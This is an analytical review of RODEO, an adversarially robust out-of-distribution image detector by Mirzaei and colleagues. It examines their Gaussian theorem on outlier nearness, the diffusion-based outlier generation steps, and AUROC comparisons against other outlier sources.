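Mirzaei and colleagues argue that a robust detector needs outliers that are close to the ID data, varied, and clearly outside the known classes. They support nearness with a theorem about three Gaussian clusters with standard deviation 1. The ID data are centred at zero, the test OOD data at a and the outliers at a′, which is at least as far out as a. The best classifier for ID data and outliers is the plane halfway between them. If an attacker can move any point by up to ε, the error rates on ID and OOD data are

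$$1-\Phi\!\left(\frac{\lVert a'\rVert}{2}-\epsilon\right) \quad\text{and}\quad 1-\Phi\!\left(\lVert a\rVert\cos\theta-\frac{\lVert a'\rVert}{2}-\epsilon\right)$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and θ is the angle between a and a′. Suppose the OOD data lie at distance 4, the outliers lie in the same direction, and ε is 0.5. Outliers at distance 4 give an error rate of 6.7% on both groups. At distance 6, the plane moves outward and the detector misses 31% of OOD points.

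The theorem leaves out ID points that the detector wrongly rejects. Outliers at distance 2 would pull the plane inward, and the detector would reject 31% of ID points. More importantly, the outliers' distance changes the plane's position but not its direction, so an engineer who sets the threshold from ID data, as is usual, would get the same detector at every distance. AUROC doesn't depend on the threshold, so the theorem can't account for the paper's AUROC results.

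The argument for diverse outliers is stronger. If all the outliers lie on one side of the ID data, the detector misses OOD points on the other side, and the worst-case error is 50%. Outliers on every side give a ball-shaped detector with no errors, provided that each cluster is very tight. In this model, the outliers can lie almost twice as far out as the OOD data, because the boundary forms halfway between the outliers and the ID data.

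A small experiment in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* shows the same weakness with images. It uses a classifier for keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of the reject class. The network recognised bottles and cans as out-of-distribution but did poorly on hamsters and mice, which are more like porcupines than cups.

RODEO generates its outliers from ID images in four steps:

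1. Find words close in meaning to the class name, such as "nail" for "screw", and add descriptions of damage, such as "broken screw". Drop words that are too similar to a known class.
2. Add noise to an ID image and let a diffusion model remove it, guided towards one of these words by CLIP, which measures how well an image matches a text.
3. Discard the result if it still matches the original class name too well.
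4. Train a classifier with a reject class, using adversarial changes to both ID images and outliers.

The third step addresses contradictory targets. The limit is the average match between ImageNet photographs and wrong labels, so it is strict enough to discard many genuine outliers too.

To test the outliers separately from the training, Mirzaei and colleagues kept the adversarial training and changed only the outlier source. In each test, the ID data are a single class or the normal images of a medical or industrial dataset. The figures are AUROC, and the means cover six datasets:

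| Outliers | CIFAR-10, attacked | MNIST, attacked | Head CT scans, attacked | Mean, attacked | Mean, no attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 15.2% | 11.6% | 0.5% | 7.1% | 54.8% |
| ImageNet photographs | 69.3% | 42.8% | 1.3% | 36.5% | 76.6% |
| ImageNet blended with ID images | 30.8% | 1.7% | 20.6% | 25.3% | 62.6% |
| Dream-OOD | 24.7% | 51.4% | 1.2% | 22.7% | 62.4% |
| RODEO | 70.2% | 94.6% | 68.6% | 65.6% | 85.1% |

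As training outliers, ordinary ImageNet photographs do almost as well as those generated by RODEO on CIFAR-10, but far worse on digits and brain scans, which look nothing like ImageNet. This fits the idea that outliers have to resemble the ID data, and it is the best evidence that near-distribution outliers help under adversarial attack. It also suggests that a special generator adds little when a varied pool of similar images is available.

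But moving outliers closer to the ID data doesn't always improve detection. Blending ImageNet photographs with ID images moves them closer, yet it more than halves the AUROC under attack on CIFAR-10. The blends contain parts of the known class, so training the network to reject them may create the same conflict as hidden ID images do. Mirzaei and colleagues give each outlier set a single score that rises with both nearness and diversity. On CIFAR-10 the blends score slightly higher than the plain photographs (3.34 against 3.21), so the score doesn't predict which set works better. It also doesn't separate nearness from diversity.

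RODEO's second step could be used to separate the effect of the outliers' nearness from the effect of their subjects. Adding more noise in this step moves the result further from the original image, and the method currently picks the amount at random. Training one detector for each noise level, with the same text prompts every time, would vary nearness while keeping the subjects the same.

Training a detector to withstand attacks lowers its performance on unaltered images. Across eleven datasets, RODEO's mean AUROC without an attack is 83.7%, compared with 90.1% for Transformaly, a detector that uses pretrained features and falls to 3.7% under attack. Mirzaei and colleagues attribute RODEO's lower score to the usual trade-off of adversarial training, and report that detection on unaltered images improves when they train on the same kind of outliers without adversarial training.
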